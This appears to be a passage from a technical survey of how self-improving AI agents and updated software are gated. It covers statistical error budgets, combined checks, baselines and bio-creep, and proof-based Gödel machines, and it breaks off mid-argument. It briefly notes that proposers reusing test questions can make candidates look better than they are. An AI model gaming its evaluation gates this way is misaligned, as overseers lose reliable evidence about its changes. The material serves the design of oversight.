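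The budget is only part of the reason the power is low. Even at 5%, the gate's test has less than half the power of the best test. It works like PACE but bets a fifth of its stake each time, and a bet that size roughly breaks even at a 55% win rate. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six bet sizes, some much smaller, but it did worse, with 1.7% power at the tenth test. Before the gate's test, a quick screen on four observations passes only 39% of these improvements. Overall, a candidate with this gain has a 1.8% chance of acceptance at the tenth test.

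More evidence can make up for a stricter level, and the amount needed grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of 1/α_k. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple averaging test, about 1,800 observations are enough for 80% power against this gain at a level of 5%. The tenth test needs about 3,300 and the hundredth about 4,500, which is only two and a half times as many as at 5%, although the hundredth level is 10,100 times smaller. A shared budget is therefore practical for a gate that can collect more data, but a gate with a fixed set of questions loses much of its power.

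In the prompt-edit example, if only eight of the 40 questions separate the two versions, the strongest possible record is eight wins and no losses. Two equal versions would produce that record with a probability of 0.39%. It would pass the third test, where the level is 0.42%. The level for the fourth test is 0.25%, so from then on even a perfect record on eight questions would fail.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

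In Wu and colleagues' numerical experiment, described earlier, a program chose settings for a method of calculating integrals. They ran each gate 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. The quick screen compared the two versions on eight randomly drawn tasks. The other gates ran this screen and then a longer test.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final share of tasks solved | Comparisons per run |
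|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screen, then a test at 5% per decision | none observed | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test with a shared budget | none observed | 77.66% | 2,848 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine eliminated the observed errors and gained just under two points, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons as the quick screen. The ordinary 5% test did the same with slightly fewer comparisons, so the benefit came from testing properly rather than from sharing the error budget. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even the quick screen made no false acceptances. All three gates then reached the same score, though the Statistical Gödel Machine used about three times as many comparisons as the screen.

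In the simulations with invented gains, the shared budget prevented some errors, nearly all of them acceptances of changes with no effect. It also lowered the final score in all four simulated settings. When the largest available gain was 0.25 per change and the mix of candidates stayed fixed, the gate accepted 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4, lost about 4% of the total gain, and used 20% more observations. When the largest gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 improvements per run instead of 1.30 and lost about three quarters of the total gain.

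Errors hardly accumulated under the 5% limit over 40 rounds, partly because few useless candidates reached the main test. About 30% of the candidates had no effect, and the screen would let through 5 in 16 of those, or fewer than four per run. Fewer than 4% of runs contained a false acceptance, which implies that the main test accepted only about 1% of the useless candidates that reached it. A run of thousands of rounds would produce many more false acceptances, which would strengthen the case for a shared budget.

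Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a real training run, using an image classifier with 100 categories. The first candidate had trained for longer at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, only the candidate was right 3,941 times and only the incumbent was right 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but in the test only it was right on 401 images and only the incumbent was right on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. A 5% per-decision limit would have led to the same two decisions. The two tests took about a minute, compared with four hours of training. When test data are this plentiful and testing is this quick, a gate can easily work with a small share of the error budget.

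### When acceptances run out

Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a fixed family-wise budget will eventually stop accepting anything, however many improvements the proposer finds, if two conditions hold. First, the levels add up to at most δ. Second, there is a fixed number C such that no set of test results is more than C times as probable for the actual candidate as for a useless one.

Under the second condition, even the best possible results provide only limited evidence. So if the gate accepts a useless candidate with probability at most α_k, it accepts any candidate with probability at most C × α_k. Over the whole run, the expected number of acceptances is at most C × δ. This is finite, so the probability of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

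Any gate that uses at most N win-or-loss observations per test meets the second condition with C = 2ᴺ, because the most extreme record is N wins in a row, which a useless candidate produces with probability 1/2ᴺ. In the prompt example, a candidate that won all 40 questions would pass only until about test 234,000. After that, the level is below 1/2⁴⁰, so no candidate can pass.

The bound is very little help in predicting when acceptances will stop in practice. With 512 observations, C is about 10¹⁵⁴, so the limit on the expected number of acceptances is enormous. Power falls to 1% by the fortieth test, which matters much sooner.

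A gate can avoid this result by collecting more evidence as the run goes on. In the example above, the number of observations needed for 80% power grows so slowly that a gate could keep accepting improvements of the same size indefinitely. The proof also doesn't cover some kinds of measurement, such as those with errors that follow a bell curve, because a very high score can then be arbitrarily strong evidence and no fixed C exists. It may not cover tests that share evidence either. Scrivens finds a related limit for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe, which levels that shrink slowly enough may also avoid.

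Starting a new error budget whenever the old one runs low would restore power but break the original guarantee. Ten successive budgets of 5% allow up to a 50% chance of at least one false acceptance during the run.

### Budgets that recover

Statisticians call the loss of power over a long run of tests "alpha-death". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the problem for medical software whose makers want to keep updating it after approval. One of its policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. When a test falls outside the window, its share of the error budget becomes available again.

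In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per window of about 15 time points. Power therefore never falls to zero, but a run of 150 time points could have about two bad approvals. When proposed updates alternated between getting better and getting worse, a simple 5% test against the current version produced higher average performance than the budgeted policies because its levels were more lenient. The same test did badly in another simulation, where small tolerated losses built up.

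A gate can also earn budget back by accepting candidates. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews this approach, called alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008. In one version, the gate starts with a budget of 0.05 and stakes part of it on each test. It loses the stake if the candidate fails, and gets it back plus another 0.05 if the candidate passes. With stakes of 0.005, ten failures in a row would use up the initial budget, but if the tenth candidate passed after nine failures, the gate would have 0.055.

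This works because the limit is on the share of acceptances that are false. Each acceptance increases the total, so more of them can be false without exceeding that share. A family-wise limit doesn't allow this, since a single false acceptance counts as a failure however many correct ones came before it.

Robertson and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 simulated tests in which real effects averaged three standard errors. Dividing a fixed 5% error budget among the tests detected fewer than 20% of the real effects, whatever their share of the tests. A method called LORD++, which earns budget back, detected substantially more unless real effects were very rare. Running every test at the 5% level detected a large share of the real effects, but when only 1% of effects were real, about 65% of its findings were false. The methods that earned budget back kept the false share of their findings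 below 5%.

If improvements are common at first and then become rare, the error budget earned early can allow many false acceptances later, a problem known as "piggybacking". *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) counters this by giving older decisions less weight.

### TRUST

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) adapts the false discovery rate to self-improving agents in a gate called TRUST. TRUST limits the "false evolution rate", the expected share of accepted changes that lower the score by at least a set tolerance, ε. With a tolerance of 0.10, accepting a change that loses nine points doesn't count as an error, so three such changes could lower the score by 27 points without raising the false evolution rate.

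The tolerance makes acceptance much easier. PACE ignores ties, but in TRUST a tie counts in the candidate's favor, because it is evidence that the candidate isn't ten points worse.

The total budget, q, is the highest false evolution rate allowed. Before each test, TRUST charges part of the remaining budget and sets the level at

level = charge × (acceptances so far + 1)

up to a maximum. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, q was 0.30 and each run had 30 rounds. Spread evenly, that is a charge of 0.01 per round. The level then starts at 1%, rises to 5% after four acceptances and reaches 10% after nine, if the maximum allows it. The budget itself never refills, but the same charge pays for a more lenient test after each acceptance.

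The guarantee again comes from adding up probabilities. If TRUST has accepted R changes and then falsely accepts another, that change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all the changes accepted by the end of the run. The chance of falsely accepting it is at most the level, so it adds at most level/(R + 1) to the expected false share. This bound equals the charge, and the charges never add up to more than q.

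A language model adjusts how much of the error budget each round uses, based on how promising the candidate looks. Its mistakes can waste budget but can't break the guarantee, because TRUST sets the amount before testing and never uses more than remains. In the one setting where Gao and colleagues removed this adjustment, the final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, which is within the noise.

One weakness of TRUST is that it reuses test questions from a pool of 200 across rounds. The proposer can learn from earlier results, which makes later candidates look better than they are. TRUST subtracts a correction to offset this, but the guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues give no way to determine that size from data. With no correction, 23% of the changes accepted in one setting failed to improve the held-out score. That fell to 10% with the correction they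 used and to zero with one three times as large.

### Five gates compared

Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with greedy acceptance, PACE and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agents could change their own reasoning instructions, memory, workflow and choice of background text. There were six settings, which combined two language models with three sets of problems: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several passages), DROP (reading questions that often involve arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). Each gate had five runs per setting and used up to 40 questions per round. Another 300 questions served only to measure the results. These are averages over the six settings:

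| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't improve the score | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | none accepted | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The version with the Bernstein test accepted nothing in 30 runs, and the one with the Hoeffding test accepted three changes in total. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that family-wise limits are too conservative in practice, but their settings suggest a more specific explanation. The error budget for these gates was a 50% chance of a false acceptance over the whole run, ten times the 5% in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The first test had a level of 12.5%, more lenient than PACE's 5% or TRUST's usual starting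 level of 1%.

Much of the difference comes from the tests themselves. Suppose a candidate never loses a question in the first round and every answer is either right or wrong. With 40 questions and an even spread of its budget, TRUST needs five wins to accept the candidate, while PACE needs eight. The standard Hoeffding formula needs 13, and by the tenth test it needs 19, because it allows for the widest possible variation in results even when most questions are ties. The Bernstein test uses the actual variation but adds a penalty that is large in small samples. Both differ from the betting test and the exact win-loss test that Wu and colleagues used in their revised experiments.

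TRUST also had an easier criterion to meet. The Statistical Gödel Machine and PACE require evidence that a candidate is better, while TRUST requires evidence only that it isn't ten points worse. TRUST's budget also allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to be at least that bad. Its results were far better than this limit, although PACE accepted a smaller share of changes that failed to improve the score. The comparison shows that TRUST's combination of settings worked well on these problems, but not how much of the advantage came from limiting the share of false acceptances, because the tolerance and the statistical test also changed.

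The agents also started with deliberate weaknesses, so a few large improvements were available early and a gate could do well by accepting those and little else. TRUST accepted only about one in seven improvements but had the highest average gain. Greedy acceptance finished 1.2 points behind and had the highest final score in two of the six settings, even though nearly half the changes it accepted didn't help. Its scores were less stable, and its largest drop during a run averaged about five points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for TRUST.

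## Requiring several checks and choosing what to compare with

Most of the gates discussed so far rely on one test of one average score. Many real gates require several checks, such as automated tests, a security review and a manager's approval. How a gate combines its checks can affect its strictness as much as the threshold on any one of them, and so can the choice of which version to compare the candidate with.

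### Three ways to combine three checks

Suppose each of three checks passes 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, and the checks make their mistakes independently. The gate could require a candidate to pass all three checks, at least two, or at least one. The last column of the table assumes that 200 of every 1,000 candidates are good, as in the earlier examples.

| Rule | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Precision |
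|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 90% | 20% | 53% |
| All three must pass | 73% | 0.8% | 96% |
| Two of three must pass | 97% | 10% | 70% |
| Any one is enough | 99.9% | 49% | 34% |

A good candidate has a 73% chance of passing all three checks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a bad one has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single check because it is based on three times as much evidence. The other two rules are based on the same extra evidence, but each reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

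The best rule again depends on how much a bad change loses relative to what a good change gains. Out of 1,000 candidates, the two-of-three rule accepts about 49 more good ones than the all-must-pass rule and about 77 more bad ones, so it is better only if a bad change loses less than about 0.63 times what a good one gains. If half the candidates were good, that limit would rise to about 2.5 times. Accepting candidates that pass any one check is better than two-of-three only if a bad change loses less than about 2% of what a good one gains.

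Each additional required check keeps out fewer bad candidates than the one before. Three checks keep out all but one bad candidate in 125. Seven would keep out all but one in 78,000, but they would also reject more than half of the good candidates. A team that adds a required check after every incident can therefore reject many useful changes while gaining very little extra protection.

### When the checks share their errors

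Checks often miss the same faults. For example, three reviews by the same language model may all overlook the same bug. Cheng and colleagues point out that false acceptance rates multiply only if the errors are independent. If every check wrongly passes the same candidates, adding checks does not lower the false acceptance rate.

Most cases probably fall in between. In the middle column below, 10% of bad candidates have a fault that none of the checks can detect, and the checks are independent on the rest. Each check on its own still passes 20% of bad candidates.

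| Rule | Bad candidates accepted, independent errors | With a shared blind spot | With identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Two of three must pass | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Any one is enough | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

The blind spot hurts the strictest rule most. If good candidates still pass independently, its precision falls from 96% to 64%, and adding more checks of the same kind can never bring the false acceptance rate below 10%. Overlap helps, however, when all three checks reject the same good candidates, because the strictest rule then accepts 90% of good candidates instead of 73%.

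Cheng and colleagues measured this overlap in their gate for an agent that repairs programs. The gate uses public examples that the agent can see, private tests that it can't, and "metamorphic" checks, which test relationships between a program's outputs without needing the right answer. In 479 comparisons of a proposed instruction with the current one, the public examples wrongly favored 209 proposals, 197 of them harmful. A score based on the private and metamorphic checks wrongly favored 12, three of them harmful.

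Also requiring a pass on the public examples would not have removed any of the 12 remaining mistakes, even though the correlation between the errors of these two scores was only 0.16. The correlation was low mainly because one score made so many more errors than the other. To judge whether a second check is worth adding, it is more useful to count how many of the first check's false acceptances it catches. In a later experiment, a gate that used only the private tests and a program-safety check made the same decision as the full gate in all 324 cases.

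A second check helps more when it looks for a different kind of fault. SAGE, a gate built by Wang and colleagues, requires statistical evidence of a gain and limits the share of already solved problems that an edit may break. Under greedy acceptance, accepted edits broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of those problems, depending on the task and model. SAGE lowered this share in 19 of 20 settings and had the highest final score in all 20.

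SAGE can also give losses more weight than wins. If a loss counts double, a candidate has to win two thirds of its decisive comparisons to break even. The earlier record of twelve wins and four losses would then be weak evidence, since a break-even candidate would do at least that well 34% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would still pass a 5% test, because such a candidate would do that well only 3.9% of the time.

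### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Organizations face a similar choice when they decide who can approve a project. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modeled it in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a first reviewer and then a superior approve it. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve it alone, so a project that one rejects gets a second chance with the other. An engineer whose employer rejects an idea benefits from a polyarchy if a rival firm then supports it.

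If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree, which is the only case where the two systems reach different decisions.

With reviewers as good as the checks above, the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99% and 36%. Using G for the gain from a good project and L for the loss from a bad one, the polyarchy does better when

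base rate × p(1 − p) for good projects × G > (1 − base rate) × p(1 − p) for bad projects × L

Here p(1 − p) is 0.09 for good projects and 0.16 for bad ones. If G equals L, the polyarchy is better only when more than 64% of proposed projects are good. The polyarchy also takes more work when few projects are good. If 200 of 1,000 projects are good, its second reviewer sees the 660 that the first one rejected, while the hierarchy's second reviewer sees the 340 that the first one approved.

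Reviewers can adjust their standards to the system they work in. Suppose each reviewer tests a candidate on a separate set of 40 questions, scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example, and the whole system is allowed to accept 2.3% of useless candidates. Each reviewer can then use a threshold of about 1.03 in a hierarchy but needs about 2.28 in a polyarchy. The hierarchy accepts 24% of improvements and the polyarchy 19%, compared with 16% for a single reviewer with a threshold of 2.

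Averaging the two scores and applying one threshold does better than either, with 28%. A reviewer's "yes" or "no" doesn't show whether a candidate passed barely or easily. When checks produce comparable scores, a gate should usually combine the scores before applying a threshold. Separate verdicts make more sense when the checks measure different things, since a program's speed shouldn't make up for a security hole.

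### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies require someone outside a software team, often a manager or a change advisory board, to approve each change before release. This works like an extra layer of hierarchy. DORA, a long-running research program on software delivery that is now part of Google, has studied the practice through surveys.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing outside approval released less often and took longer to deliver changes and to restore service after a failure. These teams had no lower a change failure rate, which is the share of releases that cause a problem needing a fix. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report, *Accelerate State of DevOps*, found that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among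 the low performers, again with no sign of a lower failure rate.

Shared errors are one possible explanation. A board that reads the team's summary knows little that the team doesn't, so it will tend to miss the same faults. Waiting for approval may also encourage teams to bundle small changes into big releases, which are harder to test and repair. The failures this adds could offset those the board prevents.

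The surveys can't establish that approval boards are useless, though. They only measure correlation, and a company may have introduced a board because its releases kept failing. If boards cut failures by a third, but companies only set them up when their failure rate is 50% higher than elsewhere, companies with and without boards would report the same failure rate. The surveys also rely on people's own estimates, and a simple failure rate counts a broken button and a lost database equally. The finding on delay is easier to believe, because an extra approval step takes time. A company could learn more by sending some low-risk changes to the board at random and comparing their results with those of the other low-risk changes.

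### The incumbent, the start or the best level so far

A gate that runs for a long time also has to decide what "no worse" means. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study this for systems that work on several categories of task. Their gate accepts a candidate if it meets two conditions:

candidate's average score − incumbent's average score ≥ margin

candidate's score in each category ≥ baseline for that category − tolerance

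The margin makes it harder for a candidate to pass by luck. The tolerance allows small losses in a category, since almost any change makes something slightly worse. The baseline can be the incumbent's score, the score at the start of the run, or the best score that any accepted version has reached. The incumbent's score falls whenever the gate accepts a loss, but the other two baselines never fall.

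Hamm and Zhang illustrate this effect with a chain of proposed changes to a system with two categories. They assume the gate measures every score exactly, so chance plays no part. The margin is 0.5 points and the tolerance is 2 points. The system starts at 50% in the first category and 10% in the second. Six changes raise the first category to 80% without lowering the second, and every version of the gate accepts them.

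Each of the next 25 changes adds 3.5 points to the second category and subtracts 1.9 from the first. Each therefore raises the average by 0.8 points, which is above the margin, and its loss in the first category is within the tolerance. Whether the gate accepts them depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Later changes accepted | First category | Second category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 97.5% | 65.0% |
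| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Best level so far | 1 | 78.1% | 13.5% | 45.8% |

When the baseline is the incumbent, every loss looks acceptable, but together the losses lower the first category by 47.5 points. Using the start as the baseline stops the decline just below 50%. With the best level as the baseline, the gate accepts one of these changes and rejects the next, which would have left the first category 3.8 points below its peak.

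The incumbent baseline also produces the highest average, so it is sometimes the right choice. If both categories are kinds of arithmetic and users need them equally, the gain in the second is worth the loss in the first. But if the first category measures how often the system refuses to help with a crime, no gain in arithmetic should justify the loss.

With an incumbent baseline, only the margin limits the total loss, because it uses up some of the available improvement at every step. In the worst chain with two categories and the settings above, one category can lose 66 points in 33 steps. A margin of 0.1 points would allow 45 steps and a loss of 90 points. TRUST's ten-point tolerance allows the same kind of decline.

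A fixed baseline limits the total loss however many changes the gate accepts. The limit is the tolerance plus twice the largest measurement error. For example, suppose errors can be up to 5 points. A category that truly starts at 80% might measure 75%, and a candidate that truly scores 68% might measure 73%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the gate accepts the candidate, and the category has lost 12 points. Later changes can't increase the loss beyond 12 points, because the gate compares every candidate with the same 75%.

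### What the baselines did in experiments

Hamm and Zhang tested five gates on a small language model while a second copy of the model kept rewriting the first copy's instructions. They chose six categories of mathematical problem, including multiplication and simple geometry, because gains in some categories often came with losses in others. Of 100 trial edits, 66 raised the average score while lowering at least one category by more than five points. Each gate had 15 runs of 50 decisions. A run "lost a category" if an accepted version scored more than 20 points below the starting score in that category.

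| Gate | Runs that lost a category | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 7 of 15 | 44 points |
| Margin only | 6 of 15 | 40 points |
| Margin, incumbent baseline | 0 of 15 | 34 points |
| Margin, start baseline | 0 of 15 | 37 points |
| Margin, best-level baseline | 0 of 15 | 34 points |

Without a category check, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, compared with none of 30 when each category was checked against a fixed baseline. With this check, the average gain was 6 to 10 points lower than with greedy acceptance. The incumbent baseline prevented losses equally well, because those runs accepted only about four edits each and small losses had little chance to add up. The experiment is good evidence for checking each category, but it can't show that a fixed baseline is better than a moving one.

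All 13 runs had regained the lost category by the end. In one, an accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. In another, a category was lost for 21 of the 50 decisions but finished at 89%. These dips hardly matter if nobody uses the system until the run is over. But if each accepted version goes straight to users, some of them get a system that no longer does what they need, and a test of the final version won't reveal it.

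The evidence against moving baselines comes from longer simulations, in which Hamm and Zhang set the true scores themselves. They used three invented problems, with 300 decisions per run. When the categories conflicted strongly, the incumbent baseline lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the problem, while the fixed baselines did so in fewer than 1%. In the problem with the most losses, the incumbent baseline had lost a category in 15% of runs after 100 decisions, 40% after 200 and 58% after 300, as we would expect if small losses were accumulating.

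Reducing the tolerance to zero can make a moving baseline safe, but it leads to smaller gains. At a moderate level of conflict, a gate that allowed no measured loss against the incumbent gained 8, 53 and 3 points in the three problems. A gate with a fixed start baseline and a 5-point tolerance gained 46, 58 and 16 points and protected the categories about as well. Allowing small losses against a fixed baseline is therefore usually better than forbidding any loss against a moving one.

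With a start baseline, the system can lose improvements it made during the run. In the language-model experiment, a category fell more than 20 points below its best level in 4 of 15 runs with the start baseline and in none with the best-level baseline. But the best-level baseline can stop a search sooner, because every new record becomes a requirement for all later candidates. Hamm and Zhang suggest reserving it for categories where users need to keep every gain.

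### How large a margin should be

A margin above the largest likely measurement error guarantees that every accepted change truly raises the average. For a system with K categories and n questions in each, Hamm and Zhang's limit on that error is

√( 2 × ln(2/δ) / (K × n) )

where δ is the chance that the error in a single decision exceeds the limit. With six categories, 100 questions in each and a 5% error budget shared equally over 300 decisions, this is 17.7 points. They set the margin slightly higher, at 19 points. Across 18,000 simulated runs, more than five million decisions in all, the gate accepted one edit.

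With much more evidence, a gate can keep the guarantee and still achieve most of the possible gain. With 20,000 questions per category, the margin falls to 1.4 points, and at moderate conflict the gate with a start baseline achieved 86% of the gain possible with perfect measurement. Each decision then requires 240,000 answers, because both versions must answer every question. Across all simulations with guaranteed margins, the gates accepted 608,743 edits, none of which lowered the true average.

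These margins are larger than necessary because the formula allows for the most variable results possible. In further simulations with 1,200 and 5,000 questions per category, halving the guaranteed margin still let through no edits that failed to raise the average. With 100 questions and a much smaller margin of two standard errors, 5.7% of accepted edits had no true gain. For most systems, that would be a far better compromise than accepting no edits.

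Even a small margin mattered for the language model once its instructions were already good and real improvements were rare. The gate drew new questions for each decision. With no margin, the average fell by more than two points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain. A margin of one standard error prevented all such falls. The gate then accepted about a third as many edits, and the final gain was 3.4 points, compared with 3.7 with no margin. A margin of two standard errors cut the gain to 1.3 points. But a margin protects only the average. In the simulations with guaranteed margins and no category check, a category could still lose up to 60 points.

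### Bio-creep and updates to medical devices

Drug researchers have long known about the danger of a moving baseline. When an effective treatment exists, a company may run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a set amount. Suppose the first drug cures 80% of patients and each trial allows a loss of five percentage points. If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved, the fourth replacement might cure 60%, even though all four passed. Researchers call this decline "bio-creep".

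Feng, Emerson and Simon designed their error budgets for medical software with this decline in mind, and the 2021 journal version of their paper is subtitled *A study of bio-creep*. In their simulations, repeated updates regularly made the software less accurate under simpler approval policies. A company could therefore follow its approval rule every time and still end up with a worse product than it started with.

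In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can get some future updates approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a plan that describes the intended changes, their possible effects, and how the company will develop, test and install them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

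This moves much of the regulator's decision earlier. The FDA approves a gate, and the company then uses it on candidates that didn't exist when the gate was approved. The margin, the tolerance and the baseline therefore matter a great deal when the FDA reviews the plan. A plan that only requires each update to be nearly as good as the last one would allow bio-creep.

US law blocks one route to drift. Companies can often bring a new device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, they must compare it with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under a predetermined change control plan. This stops unreviewed updates from becoming the baseline for other products, but some drift is still possible because each newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for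 the next.

Other regulators are moving in the same direction. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt these plans. Regulation of generative AI is less settled. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate those devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

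### A tolerance that blocked the right change

A tolerance can also be too small. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a credit-applicant screening system adapting to a regulator's reinterpretation of a rule. In the hardest case, the system had checked the stake an owner held through the first company in a chain, but the new interpretation counted the effective stake through the whole chain. The right response was to replace the old check with one that calculated the effective stake.

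The gate accepted a candidate only if it significantly reduced the kind of error that had prompted it and broke no more than 0.5% of the cases that the incumbent got right. In the hardest version of this change, the system reached the correct check in only 5 of 10 runs. The gate rejected the correct replacement 24 times, and the average false-alarm rate stayed at 18.1%. With a tolerance of 1%, all ten runs reached the correct check and the false-alarm rate fell to 2.1%. In the easier versions, both tolerances worked in every run.

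The rejections came from noise. The simulation reverses 2% of results at random, using the same reversals for every version of the system. When the old check is wrong and the new one is right, a reversal makes the old check look right and the new one look wrong, which the gate counts as a broken case. By a rough calculation from Akhtyamov's figures, the correct replacement should appear to break about 0.54% of cases in the hardest version, just over the limit, so whether it passed depended on chance. A better tolerance would grow with the number of answers a candidate changes, and Akhtyamov plans to add one.

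The gate accepted no harmful change with either tolerance, so the smaller one had a drawback but no demonstrated benefit in this experiment. Most harmful candidates may have been far from the limit. One candidate in an easier version would have stopped treating official designations, the most formal kind of name match, as a reason to flag an applicant. It removed 287 false alarms but broke 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%), so the gate would have rejected it with either tolerance. The proposer also searched a fixed list of possible edits instead of using a language model, which might produce harmful changes that are harder to detect.

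The check for broken cases was still necessary. Staff reviewed every applicant the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so most missed cases stayed hidden. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a rule that accepted any change with fewer visible errors, 309 of the 550 accepted changes were harmful. In 49 of 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the applicants it should have flagged.

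Akhtyamov also tried the gate on old cases still labeled under the previous interpretation. The gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 appearances of the correct version, because the old labels counted every correct change as a mistake. A fixed baseline has the same weakness if the standard behind it changes, so the starting score then has to be recalculated under the new standard. Here, a person had to write the new rule as a program and apply it to the old cases. If that person misreads the regulator, the gate will accept changes that fit the misreading and reject those that fit the law.

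## Requiring a proof instead of a test

Every gate described so far relies on a sample of test results, so it can always make a mistake by chance. A gate could instead require a mathematical proof that a change is good before accepting it. If the assumptions behind the proof are true, such a gate never makes a false acceptance. But it also rejects every good change that nobody can prove is good.

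### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

One part of the program works on the machine's task, such as controlling a robot. Another part searches for rewrites and for proofs about them. The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as true. The axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that puts a value on each possible future. Before installing a rewrite, the machine has to prove that

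utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine won't take a small improvement if waiting is worth more. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best option open to it, as long as the axioms don't lead to a contradiction. The proof also covers later rewrites, because the value of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including how it will change itself. A looser version of the rule replaces > with ≥ and accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm.

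The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only to prove which is larger. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of one part of the proof search and takes only a moment to install. It may be easy to prove that installing it is worthwhile without knowing how much utility it adds.

### Why learning systems rarely come with proofs

Checking a finished proof is quick, but finding one can take a very long time, and some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms rich enough for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any improvement that can't be proved useful, or whose proof would take more time or memory than it has.

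Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite has no proof, humans can't do much with it either. But people can test a rewrite without proving anything. Some of Schmidhuber's own earlier programs did this, undoing a change to themselves unless they earned reward faster after it than before.

For learning systems, the axioms are usually a bigger problem than Gödel's theorem. Whether adding "show your working" to a mathematics agent's prompt raises its accuracy depends on which questions people will ask and how the model's learned weights respond to them. A proof of improvement would need an axiom about the questions, and it would have to follow the model's calculations, since there is rarely a short reason why a trained network gets an answer right.

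Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probabilities, so the proof concerns expected utility. Someone then has to supply those probabilities, and the proof is only as reliable as they are. If the axioms allow many kinds of environment, and the edit helps in some and hurts in others, even a perfect theorem prover will find no proof either way. Proof is much more practical when the environment doesn't matter, as when a programmer replaces a sorting routine with a faster one that always returns the same list. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the problem of unavailable proofs by accepting statistical evidence instead.

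### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms about the world, an agent that demands proof may be unable to approve a successor that reasons the same way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Löb's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for proving statements from them. For any statement S, such a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove this conditional for every S.

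The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if S has a proof, then S is true". Adding the assumption that S is false gives a larger system, which can prove that S has no proof in the original one. But if S has no proof there, adding "S is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger system must be inconsistent. Assuming that S is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original system can prove S.

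Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this stops an agent from approving a successor. Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only with a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design and the same proof system. The agent would like to argue as follows:

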